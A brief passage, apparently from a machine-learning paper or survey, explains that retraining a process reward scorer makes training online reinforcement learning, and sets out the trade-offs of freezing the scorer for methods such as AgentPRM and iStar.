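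Retraining the scorer on fresh attempts turns the procedure into online reinforcement learning. The student has to act in a live environment, and something has to rate its results. AgentPRM retrains its scorer in rounds and iStar at every update, but neither can do so from demonstrations alone. A developer who freezes the scorer to avoid these requirements has to keep the student close to the states in the scorer's training data, or stop training before the scores become misleading.
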